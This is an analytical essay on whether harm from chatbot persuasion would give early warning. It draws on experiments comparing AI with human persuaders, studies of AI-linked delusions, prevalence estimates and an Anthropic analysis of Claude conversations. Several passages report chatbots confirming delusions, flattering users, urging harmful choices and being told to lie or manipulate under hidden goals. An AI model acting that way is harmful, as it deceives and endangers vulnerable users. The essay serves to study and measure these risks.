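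People grew attached to ELIZA anyway. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) recalls that his secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. After typing a few sentences to it, she asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, users' sense of intimacy lasted even after Weizenbaum explained that the program understood nothing. He also wrote that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* reports. His later remark about delusional thinking referred to "quite normal people", who would be far from the most susceptible users.

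There are reasons to discount this evidence. Weizenbaum told first-time users to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never step out of that role. He also thought that a user would not defend the illusion of being understood "against all odds". Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, found that ELIZA's most famous conversation, with an unhappy young woman, exists in several versions and that somebody tidied it up before publication. They speculated that she might be a composite of several users, although they later became fairly sure they had identified the secretary. Wanting to talk to a program in private is also much less serious than losing one's savings or grip on reality.

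In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people chatted for five minutes with a human and a program at the same time, then said which was the human. They judged the two baseline programs, ELIZA and the far more capable GPT-4o, to be the human 23% and 21% of the time. For GPT-4.5 with instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, the figure was 73%. Mistaking a program for a person isn't harm, but a warning sign based on such mistakes would have appeared with ELIZA in the 1960s and would have shown no difference between ELIZA and GPT-4o.

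ELIZA therefore makes saturation plausible for emotional attachment, but much less plausible for ruin. It had too few users, many of them Weizenbaum's own students and colleagues, to reveal a harm that affects one person in 10,000.

Saturation could also happen if the most susceptible people differ from everyone else in kind. *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits* found that, for traits such as haemoglobin concentration, people further from the average were more likely to owe their position to rare genetic variants with large effects. Scores based on common variants predicted who was in the highest or lowest quarter well, but were markedly worse at predicting who was in the highest or lowest 1%. By analogy, the people whom chatbots harm most easily may have a rare condition, such as a tendency to mania, that puts their susceptibility far outside the range found in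 everyone else. Once AI had harmed all of them, the number of cases would level off.

*Take Precautionary Measures Against Superhuman AI Persuasion*, a LessWrong post, suggests that most humans may also be able to induce psychosis in someone else but don't normally want to. If so, the chatbot cases reflect a willingness that people usually lack, and they don't show that chatbots are unusually persuasive.

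A ceiling of this kind would delay the warning but not prevent it. Suppose even the weakest chatbots harm 20 people in 100,000. When the gap for everyone else falls from 5 to 4 standard deviations, the total rises only from 20 to 23, and few people would notice. But the total doubles by the time the gap is about 3.5, when the median person is still far from being harmed. If weak systems already harmed 1,000 in 100,000, the total would not double until the gap was 2.3. So how much saturation matters depends mostly on how common the existing harm is.

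### Heavy users may come before fragile ones

The model also assumes everyone faces the same pressure, but people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day presumably face more than people who ask it for recipes. Suppose exposure and resistance are unrelated, and exposure varies twice as much as resistance when both are measured in the same units of pressure. When about 3 people in 100,000 come to harm, only about one person in 6,000 would use chatbots as heavily as a typical victim, while about one in 27 would have resistance as low.

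Most first victims would then look fairly normal except for how many hours they used the AI. Allan Brooks may be an example. McGill's article describes him as a Canadian father with no history of mental illness, whom ChatGPT convinced over several weeks that he had made a world-changing discovery. One case can't show how common this is, and people may start using a chatbot heavily because they are already becoming unwell.

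Harm among heavy users would still be a warning, but mainly about heavy use. Whether it reached the typical person would depend on how much time they came to spend with AI as well as on how persuasive AI became. The two may be hard to separate, because a persuasive chatbot can persuade people to keep talking. *What parasitic AI might tell us about LLMs persuasion* describes its writer trying very personal conversations with GPT-5 and continuing for far longer than expected. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI held people's attention longer than champion debaters did, but that didn't account for its advantage in persuasion. A version limited to short, slow messages kept people talking just as long but was less persuasive. However, those conversations could last at most ten turns, so they don't show what months of daily use would do.

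### Sudden gains and chosen targets

A gain of one standard deviation a year gives useful warning only if it comes in small steps. If a single release narrowed the gap from 4 standard deviations to 1, the number of people harmed per 100,000 would jump from 3 to about 16,000, skipping the stages at which anyone could have reacted.

An AI can become more persuasive without a better underlying system. When the AI was held to the debaters' own pace, with messages that averaged about 50 words and arrived after about a minute and a half, it did no better than coached debaters, who moved opinions by about 10 percentage points. Without those limits, the AI moved opinions by about 14 points. That is a large gain from changing only the speed and length of the replies, although nobody can yet say how large it would be on the scale of resistance.

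A developer could also make a jump in persuasiveness in private. *Risks from AI persuasion* calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations, each followed by a report of their opinions. A government or company could use those reports to train a strong persuader before the public had used it, so harm among ordinary chatbot users would give no warning of such a system.

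Whoever controls the system also doesn't have to start with the easiest people. Barnes points out in the same essay that persuasion can be more targeted when you know a lot about how someone's beliefs fit together, and a careful operator could afford that research for a minister or a bank executive. If the research added five standard deviations of pressure, an official with above-average resistance could give way while general use of AI was harming only 3 people in 100,000. The expense might be easy to justify, since a 1% chance of winning a decision worth $10 million is worth $100,000, while a 50% chance of taking $1,000 from a more susceptible person is worth $500. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention people who audit AI systems, a target that matters to AI safety in particular.

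### Measurements that would test the model

Each way in which the model could fail would leave different evidence.

| What to measure | If the threshold model is right | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| How the same people respond to flattery, evidence and urgency on different days | People who give way to one tend to give way to the others | Little or no correlation |
| Rates of harm with weak and strong chatbots, for similar users and hours | Much lower with the weak chatbot | Nearly the same, which suggests saturation |
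| Rates of harm among people with equal hours of use | Much higher among the less resistant | Similar, with hours of use predicting most of the harm |
| Gains in persuasive effect from one release to the next | Small and fairly regular | Occasional large jumps |
| Who comes to harm first in deliberate campaigns | The least resistant | People with money, authority or access |

The most informative comparison would follow two groups of users through the same change in AI. Suppose the rate of harm among lonely users rises from 135 to 621 in 100,000. In the model, that means the gap for them has narrowed by half a standard deviation. If their hours of use haven't changed, the gap for everyone else should have narrowed by the same amount, so the rate among other users should rise from about 3 to 23. If it stays at 3, the AI has become better at exploiting something that other people lack, and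 harm among lonely users is a poor predictor of harm to anyone else.

Ordinary experiments are too small to tell a rate of 3 from a rate of 23, which would take something like 100,000 users in each group. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 6,923 people, a large sample for the field. In practice, a big enough study would probably have to use the records of the companies that run the chatbots.

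## In experiments, does AI persuade some kinds of people much more than others?

Experiments have usually found only small differences in how much AI persuades people of different ages, politics, personalities and levels of expertise. People's existing views on the topic, and how sure they are of them, seem to matter more. This is evidence against the idea that a few recognisable kinds of people are far easier for AI to persuade than everyone else. It is much weaker evidence about rare individuals, because these experiments could easily miss a reaction that affects one person in 10,000.

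### Parallel movement in human persuasion

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that different groups tend to respond to new information about a political issue by shifting their views in its direction, by similar amounts. Suppose an article makes a case for raising the minimum wage. Democrats' average support might rise from 70 to 74 on a 100-point scale, and Republicans' from 40 to 44. The gap between the groups would stay the same, but neither would have become more opposed to the article's position. A 2020 study by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck is consistent with this. Across 59 experiments, political advertisements had small effects regardless of who saw them.

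These findings are group averages, so some Republicans may have moved 20 points and others not at all. They also come from politics, where changing your mind about a policy has almost no consequences for you. Participants in these experiments typically all read the same message, while a chatbot can answer each person's objections.

Some people can be in more danger than others even if AI persuasion moves everyone equally. The threshold model assumes equal movement, and the least resistant people still come to harm first because they start closer to the threshold.

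### AI against five groups of human persuaders

To compare AI with skilled humans, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations from four experiments. The first three were the British policy discussions mentioned earlier, and the researchers did not tell people whether their partner was AI or human. They instructed the AI models, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, to persuade mainly by providing information. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinions, in percentage points, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

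| Human persuaders | Background | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers among 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 coached debaters | Returning debaters, after about 8 hours with a coaching tool built around the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
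| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI moved opinions by about 13 or 14 points. The first two experiments used 275 human persuaders, including four world debating champions, and none of them had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

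Most of that 14.7-pence lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was six percentage points higher with AI than with canvassers. Even if every extra donor had given the whole pound, they would account for only about six pence of the difference. AI therefore seems to have had much of its effect on people who were willing to give something anyway.

### AI's lead is different from total susceptibility

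Hackenburg and colleagues also divided the people being persuaded into 49 overlapping groups, based on 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics. AI had a statistically significant lead over human persuaders in 45 of the groups, mostly of 3 to 10 points.

Only two characteristics, existing opinion and knowledge of the issue, clearly changed the size of AI's lead. The lead was 8.7 points among people who were relatively opposed to the policy at the start (at the 25th percentile of support) and 3.7 points among those who were relatively favourable (at the 75th). Part of this gap may be due to a lack of room to move, since someone who already rates a policy at 95 can rise only five points. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

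None of this shows who is easiest for AI to persuade overall. Suppose lonely people's views shift 20 points after talking to an AI and 14 after talking to a human, while other people's shift 10 and 4. AI's lead over humans is six points in both groups, but AI shifts lonely people's views twice as much as other people's.

To answer the question directly, someone would need to compare each group's opinions after talking to the AI with the same group's opinions after the non-political chat. Hackenburg and colleagues have published their data, so this is probably possible now.

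The subgroup analysis is still useful because if AI were especially good at persuading young people, for example, and human persuaders were not, its lead over humans should have been much larger among the young. The analysis found nothing like that for any characteristic it covered, apart from the moderate effects of opinion and knowledge.

This may be partly because AI's advantage probably comes from the large volume of plausible information it provides. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted the effect on opinions very well. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had made up. If that volume of information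 is what persuades people, it isn't obvious who would be unusually open to it, and it might even be people who enjoy weighing up arguments.

### Who follows an AI that is always wrong?

One experiment suggests instead that people who enjoy hard thinking are a little more resistant. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), American psychology students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated how sure they were of each answer. Some of them then discussed five of the questions with an AI that was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie.

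In the third of their four experiments, the researchers based the last conversation on the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The AI argued for the wrong answer. Among students whose AI had already been wrong four times in a row, 48% gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of students whose AI had been right four times. There were only about 50 students in each group, so each figure is uncertain by about 14 points either way, and the difference could easily be chance.

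Those students never learned which answers were right. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after every conversation, only 21% followed the AI that had always been wrong, compared with 67% for the one that had been right. So people can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but they seem to need someone else to tell them it was wrong. Chatbot users rarely get such prompt and clear feedback, especially on advice about a relationship or a long-term investment.

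Students' confidence also mattered. In the second experiment, nobody received feedback, and the last question was one the student felt unsure about. The AI persuaded about nine in ten students, regardless of its record.

Personal traits mattered less than feedback, which made a difference of 27 percentage points when the AI was always wrong. After the conversations, the students completed the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, a questionnaire that grew out of research on internet scams. Across the first three experiments combined, students who scored one standard deviation above average were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be persuaded. At that rate, a student who scored higher than about 98% of others would be only about eight points more likely to be persuaded than the average student.

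Most of the scale's predictive power came from need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys hard thinking. Each additional standard deviation lowered the chance of being persuaded by 3.9 percentage points. Students who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability got more of those questions right at the start, but were no better at holding on to their answers.

The result for need for cognition seems to conflict with research on scams, in which victims reported putting more mental effort into the offer than non-victims did. This may be because a student can solve a probability puzzle through careful thought alone, while someone studying a fake investment may have only the scammer's documents to judge it by.

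These results have some weaknesses. The students completed the scale after the conversations, and some had just learned that the AI had fooled them, which may have affected their answers. They also had no financial incentive to get the questions right. Most were women aged about 21 at one university, so the sample may have been too similar to reveal differences that exist between, say, a student and a retired widower. Still, this is the most direct test so far of whether a susceptibility questionnaire predicts who is persuaded by an AI, and it did so only weakly.

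### Differences by subject and country

Google DeepMind's manipulation study mainly compared topics, countries and instructions across nine experiments. Akbulut and colleagues tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro, in Britain, the United States and India. The model always had a hidden goal, and for some participants it was also told to use manipulative cues. Other participants only read information cards, which favoured one side.

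The table covers people who initially leaned away from the side that the AI or the cards favoured. It shows how many had changed sides by the end, calculated from the study's published results.

| Subject | Information cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

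AI did far better than the cards on investments, but on health it beat them only when it was told to manipulate people. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, which Akbulut and colleagues think may be a side effect of its safety training. A test on one topic could therefore be a poor guide to how many people the same model would sway on another.

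Results also differed by country. India's differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American results were often similar. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to take an action such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus, but less likely to become more convinced of what they already believed.

These comparisons don't show that Indians are more susceptible to AI, because Akbulut and colleagues combined the people who had talked to the AI with those who had only read the cards. The differences could reflect how people in each country use a rating scale, or how much a bonus of 180 rupees matters to them.

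### Manipulative cues and success

Instructing the model to manipulate people had surprisingly little effect on their policy opinions. The instructions raised the share of its replies containing a manipulative cue from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%, a difference well within chance. On health, where Akbulut and colleagues did not count the cues, the same instructions raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%.

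People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to guilt more often when people were already resisting, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

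The eight cues they counted did not include flattery, the tactic most closely linked to success in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. When the AI flattered a student in its first message, the odds that the student would give in were about two and a half times as high. The experiments did not randomize flattery, so it may not have caused all of that difference. But a test that looks for fear, guilt and false urgency could miss a model that persuades people by being pleasant to them.

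Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, also found that giving an AI a hidden goal was enough to shift people toward harmful options. They asked 233 people to rate options in imaginary situations, such as choosing a product or dealing with a personal conflict, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional situations, people shifted to a harmful option 42% of the time after talking to an AI with a hidden goal, compared with 13% after talking to a neutral one. In the financial situations, they did so about 60% of the time with the hidden-goal AI and 28% or 36% of the time with the neutral one (the paper reports both figures). Giving the AI a list of psychological tactics did not increase the number of harmful choices.

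Sabour and colleagues looked for personal traits that predicted harmful choices. In the financial situations, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful choices. So did unemployed people and people who trusted AI more, but these two associations were too weak to rule out chance. The experiment had only about 39 people for each combination of topic and AI, so it could have missed moderate differences between people.

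### Does tailoring the message help?

If different people needed very different arguments, an AI that knew something about its listener should be much more persuasive. The evidence on this conflicts. Akbulut and colleagues contrast two studies. A 2024 paper by Matz and colleagues found that AI-written messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than ordinary ones. A 2025 study led by Hackenburg found only small gains from personalisation and much more benefit from filling replies with facts.

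The second study was far larger than most in this field. It involved more than 76,000 participants, 19 models and over 700 political issues, according to the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It is therefore the better guide to political conversation, though Matz and colleagues' result may still hold for other kinds of messages.

Small gains from tailoring could mean that similar arguments work on most people. They could also mean that the personal details researchers gave the models were little help in predicting what would sway a particular person. Even without such details, an AI adapts to some extent because it replies to what each person writes.

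Sabour and colleagues saw an AI adapt to the topic in this way. It tried to create pleasant feelings in 46% of its replies about emotional problems and in 30% of its replies about money, where it relied more on diversion and false urgency. If every AI in these experiments was already adapting, comparing tailored and untailored versions would understate how much people differ in what persuades them.

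### What happens over months?

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments gave their opinions again, 5 to 10 months after the original conversation. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave away.

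Lasting influence would therefore probably require repeated contact, which chatbots have with many of their users. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

Jones and colleagues expected trust in the AI to build up over five conversations, but it started high and mostly stayed there unless feedback showed that the AI was wrong. In their fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation. After four rounds of good advice, that rose to 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. But five short conversations in one sitting are very different from months of daily use.

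*Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes longer studies at AISI in which people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less. Users became most attached to models that acted moderately interested in a relationship with them. Attachment keeps people talking to a chatbot and so increases their exposure to any persuasion, though being attached isn't the same as being persuaded. It could also create differences between people that a one-off experiment would miss, because a lonely person and a busy one might respond alike to the first conversation but then have very different numbers of further conversations.

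### How a trial can miss extreme reactions

Suppose AI has an extreme effect on a very small number of people. There are several reasons why these experiments might not reveal it.

The people most at risk may never take part in these experiments. Participants signed up for online studies or needed course credit, and researchers generally dropped those who failed attention checks. Someone in the middle of a manic episode is unlikely to enroll and pass those checks. Sabour and colleagues screened out people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. This was the right thing to do, but it removed many of the people whose reactions would matter most for an early warning. Akbulut and colleagues list vulnerable groups, mental health, companionship and romance among the things they have not yet tested.

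*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly argues that a persuasion attempt that seems to fail in testing could still influence vulnerable people who were not tested. It adds that on the most serious criminal topics, even a low success rate could do great harm.

The conversations were also short, typically 14 minutes in Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments and just over a minute on average in Jones and colleagues' first experiment. A delusion that takes three weeks of nightly conversation to develop would not appear in either study.

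Low-stakes experiments may overstate how susceptible the typical person is to a serious attempt at persuasion, because people may give way easily on a physics question when nothing depends on it but resist much harder when their savings are at risk. These experiments could also miss extreme susceptibility, since asking for a £1 donation can't identify the rare person who would hand over £50,000.

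Averages can hide rare reactions even when the people who have them take part in the experiment. Suppose one person in 10,000 moves the full 100 points on an opinion scale and nobody else moves. The average rises by 0.01 points. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimates of AI's lead are uncertain by about 1.5 points either way, 150 times as much.

Measuring the spread of opinions as well as their average would help with less extreme cases. Suppose one AI moves everybody five points, while another moves one person in ten by 50 points and has no effect on the rest. Both raise the average by five points, but only the second increases the spread. If opinions initially had a standard deviation of 30 points, and the people who moved started out no different from the rest, the second AI would increase the variance by about a quarter. An experiment with 1,000 people in each group would probably detect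 that.

The same check would miss a reaction that occurs in only one person in 10,000, because that reaction would increase the variance by only about a tenth of 1%. To detect a reaction that rare, researchers would have to look for it directly, in far more people.

### How many participants would it take?

Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* explains that persuasion usually has small effects, so detecting a difference in persuasiveness between AI systems takes far more participants than most experiments have. Detecting reactions that only a few people have takes many more still.

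If each participant has a probability p of reacting, the chance that at least one of n participants reacts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a reaction affects one person in 10,000, a study needs about 30,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A single case might have happened without the AI, so researchers would need several cases and a control group to show that the AI was responsible.

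| Aim | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one reaction | About 30,000 talking to the AI |
| An 80% chance of showing that the AI causes it, if it never happens otherwise | About 79,000 in each group |
| An 80% chance of telling a rate of 2 in 10,000 from a rate of 1 in 10,000 | About 235,000 in each group |

The last row is the most realistic. It applies if one person in 10,000 would have had the reaction anyway and the AI doubles the rate, or if a new model is twice as harmful as the old one.

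About 6,800 people talked to the AI in DeepMind's nine experiments, so there is a 49% chance that they included at least one person with such a reaction. The chance is about 2% for the roughly 200 students who talked to the AI in Jones and colleagues' third experiment.

A trial with no extreme reactions is therefore only slightly reassuring. If 7,000 people talk to an AI and none of them has such a reaction, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 2,300. At a rate just under that, about 43,000 out of 100 million similar users would be harmed.

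A large sample alone would not solve the problem. With more than 76,000 participants, the 2025 study was probably large enough to include seven or eight people prone to a one-in-10,000 reaction. But it tested persuasion on political issues, and a question about taxation would not have revealed that a participant had come to believe the AI was a prophet.

A large AI company could easily afford an experiment with 470,000 people. Paying each of them for half an hour, at the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid, would cost about £2.8 million. But half an hour is too short to show what months of use can do. In a longer trial, researchers would have to help any participant they saw becoming deluded, which would prevent the outcome they were trying to count.

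## Which chatbot users have been harmed, and how?

A short experiment with a few thousand volunteers would probably miss a reaction that takes weeks to develop and affects one person in 10,000. Such reactions should show up among the hundreds of millions of people who already use chatbots for as long as they like. Since 2025, journalists, doctors, lawyers and AI companies have recorded many cases of harm. These cases are harder to interpret than experimental results, because people chose how much to use a chatbot rather than being assigned at random, and many of those harmed were already ill.

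### Delusions, dependence and deaths

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. He had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

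People often call this "AI psychosis", an informal label for delusions that arise or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually with delusions or hallucinations. AI psychosis is not a diagnosis, and most experts in a 2026 survey with 97 responses rejected it as a separate diagnostic category but took the clinical concerns seriously, according to JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*.

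Psychiatrists have begun to publish their own cases. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. She had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over the previous three months. It had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, it suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a cold and a slight fever, so a physical illness may have contributed.

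In other cases the illness clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and started treatment. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin judged the chatbot one factor among several, not the main cause.

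Dependence on a chatbot is a less dramatic harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found people who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first and became distressed about running out of messages. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms that can occur even when the chatbot writes nothing obviously unsafe.

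Chandra and colleagues cite reports that link at least 14 deaths to delusional conversations with chatbots, and they also cite five wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* describes another case, in which a teenager who had formed an emotional relationship with a Character.AI chatbot died by suicide and the family sued the company.

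A lawsuit gives one side's account. It can reveal messages that outsiders would never have seen, but it can't show what would have happened if the person had never used a chatbot. A chatbot can also fail someone at risk of suicide without having caused that risk. That failure is serious, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot persuaded the person of anything.

### How common is it?

Several estimates use very different methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of users who show signs of a crisis in a given week. Astral Codex Ten asked blog readers about people they knew. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched Danish psychiatric records. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson,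 Vassall and colleagues did the same at Vanderbilt University's medical centre in Tennessee.

| Method | What counts as a case | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of ChatGPT conversations | A user with possible signs of psychosis or mania that week | 70 |
| Scan of ChatGPT conversations | A user with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent that week | 150 |
| Scan of ChatGPT conversations | A user with signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT that week | 150 |
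| Survey of blog readers | An acquaintance with signs of AI psychosis, over about a year | 10 |
| Survey of blog readers | The same, but fully psychotic and with no known risk factors | 1 |
| Danish medical records | A psychiatric patient with potentially harmful consequences of chatbot use | 70 |
| Danish medical records | A psychiatric patient whose delusions worsened | 20 |
| Vanderbilt medical records | A mental health patient whose chatbot use worsened psychosis, December 2022 to April 2026 | 13 |

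Two of the rates are 70 only by coincidence, since one is a share of all ChatGPT users in a week and the other a share of psychiatric patients over a whole study. For the same reason, we can learn very little from the similarity between OpenAI's figures and the 0.013% reported by Bergson and colleagues, who think the figures converge.

The shares of users OpenAI reported don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some of those users would have been psychotic or suicidal without it. The shares also include false alarms, which OpenAI accepts in order to catch more real cases. For example, if three in 10,000 users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged five in 10,000 of the other users would flag about seven in 10,000 overall. That matches OpenAI's figure, but about two-thirds of the flags would be mistakes.

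By September 2026, more than one billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the shares from October 2025 still held, about 700,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.5 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Those shares may well have changed, and OpenAI warned in 2025 that it was still refining its methods and that later measurements might not be comparable.

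In a survey for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tried to count cases of AI psychosis that friends would notice. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases among themselves, their relatives, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. Alexander assumed that these groups came to about 150 people per respondent, or 623,400 in all, which gives one case in about 8,000 people. He rounded this to one in 10,000. As a check, he asked how many of the same people had an identical twin or were named Michael, and the answers came close to the true rates.

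The check supports the arithmetic, but people know their friends' names more reliably than their friends' states of mind. The stricter estimate is less certain because it depends on six people whose friends mentioned no earlier warning signs and described what sounded like real psychosis. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 280,000 to one in 48,000. Friends may also not know about someone's earlier illness.

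Medical records come from people who examined the patient, but they miss anyone who never saw a psychiatrist or whose psychiatrist didn't ask about chatbots. The Danish study covered almost 54,000 patients, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers searched for chatbot terms, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT", and found 181 notes about 126 patients. They read the notes and found 38 patients for whom chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, including 11 with worsening delusions, according to PsyPost. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says we now know enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

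Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people in mental health care. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and sorted them by what the notes said about AI. Chatbot use had worsened the psychosis of 28 patients. Another 17 had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes, and 28 more had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

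Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to study "disempowerment". They use the term for cases where a person's beliefs become less accurate, or where their value judgements or actions stop reflecting what they actually value. A single conversation seldom shows whether this has happened, so they mainly measured the potential for it.

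A small model first removed conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three kinds of distortion. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised them, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats. The table gives Anthropic's summary of the rates of severe ratings.

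| Rating | What a severe case looks like | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgement over to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many personal decisions | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
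| Attachment | The user's sense of self depends on Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | The user can't get through the day without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to Claude, for example as "Master" | 1 in 3,900 |

A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The number of people involved would be smaller, because one troubled user might account for dozens of conversations.

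Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief or acted in a way they regretted. They found signs of a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and of a regretted action in 0.018%. They consider these minimum figures, because people who send a message they regret don't always come back to tell the chatbot. The figures could also be too high, because the model that rated the conversations read only the transcripts and couldn't verify, for example, whether a user who claimed to have a stalker really did.

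More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human reviewers' ratings. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. The rates are therefore best read as rough estimates.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

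Potential for distortion generally rose with each of the four amplifying factors. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, signs of actual distortion were also more common when the factors, especially authority projection and attachment, were more severe. This fits the idea that vulnerable users come to harm first, but overlap in the definitions may explain part of the link. For example, "I only trust your ethical guidance" counts as severe value judgement distortion, and "you know better than me" as moderate authority projection. The same model rated both from the same transcript, so it may have partly scored one attitude twice.

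#### Users liked the risky conversations

Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations and found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but still above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it.

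A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss many users with delusions, because they think the conversation went well. The ratings may also help explain why chatbots tend to agree with people, since companies use human approval in training.

#### The rise during 2025

In the same rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common from late 2024 to late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Signs of actual distortion rose in the summer and then fell at the end of the period.

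People were talking to Claude more about personal subjects, but this doesn't explain the whole rise, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. The increase began at roughly the same time as the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, and a change caused only by a new model should have been more sudden.

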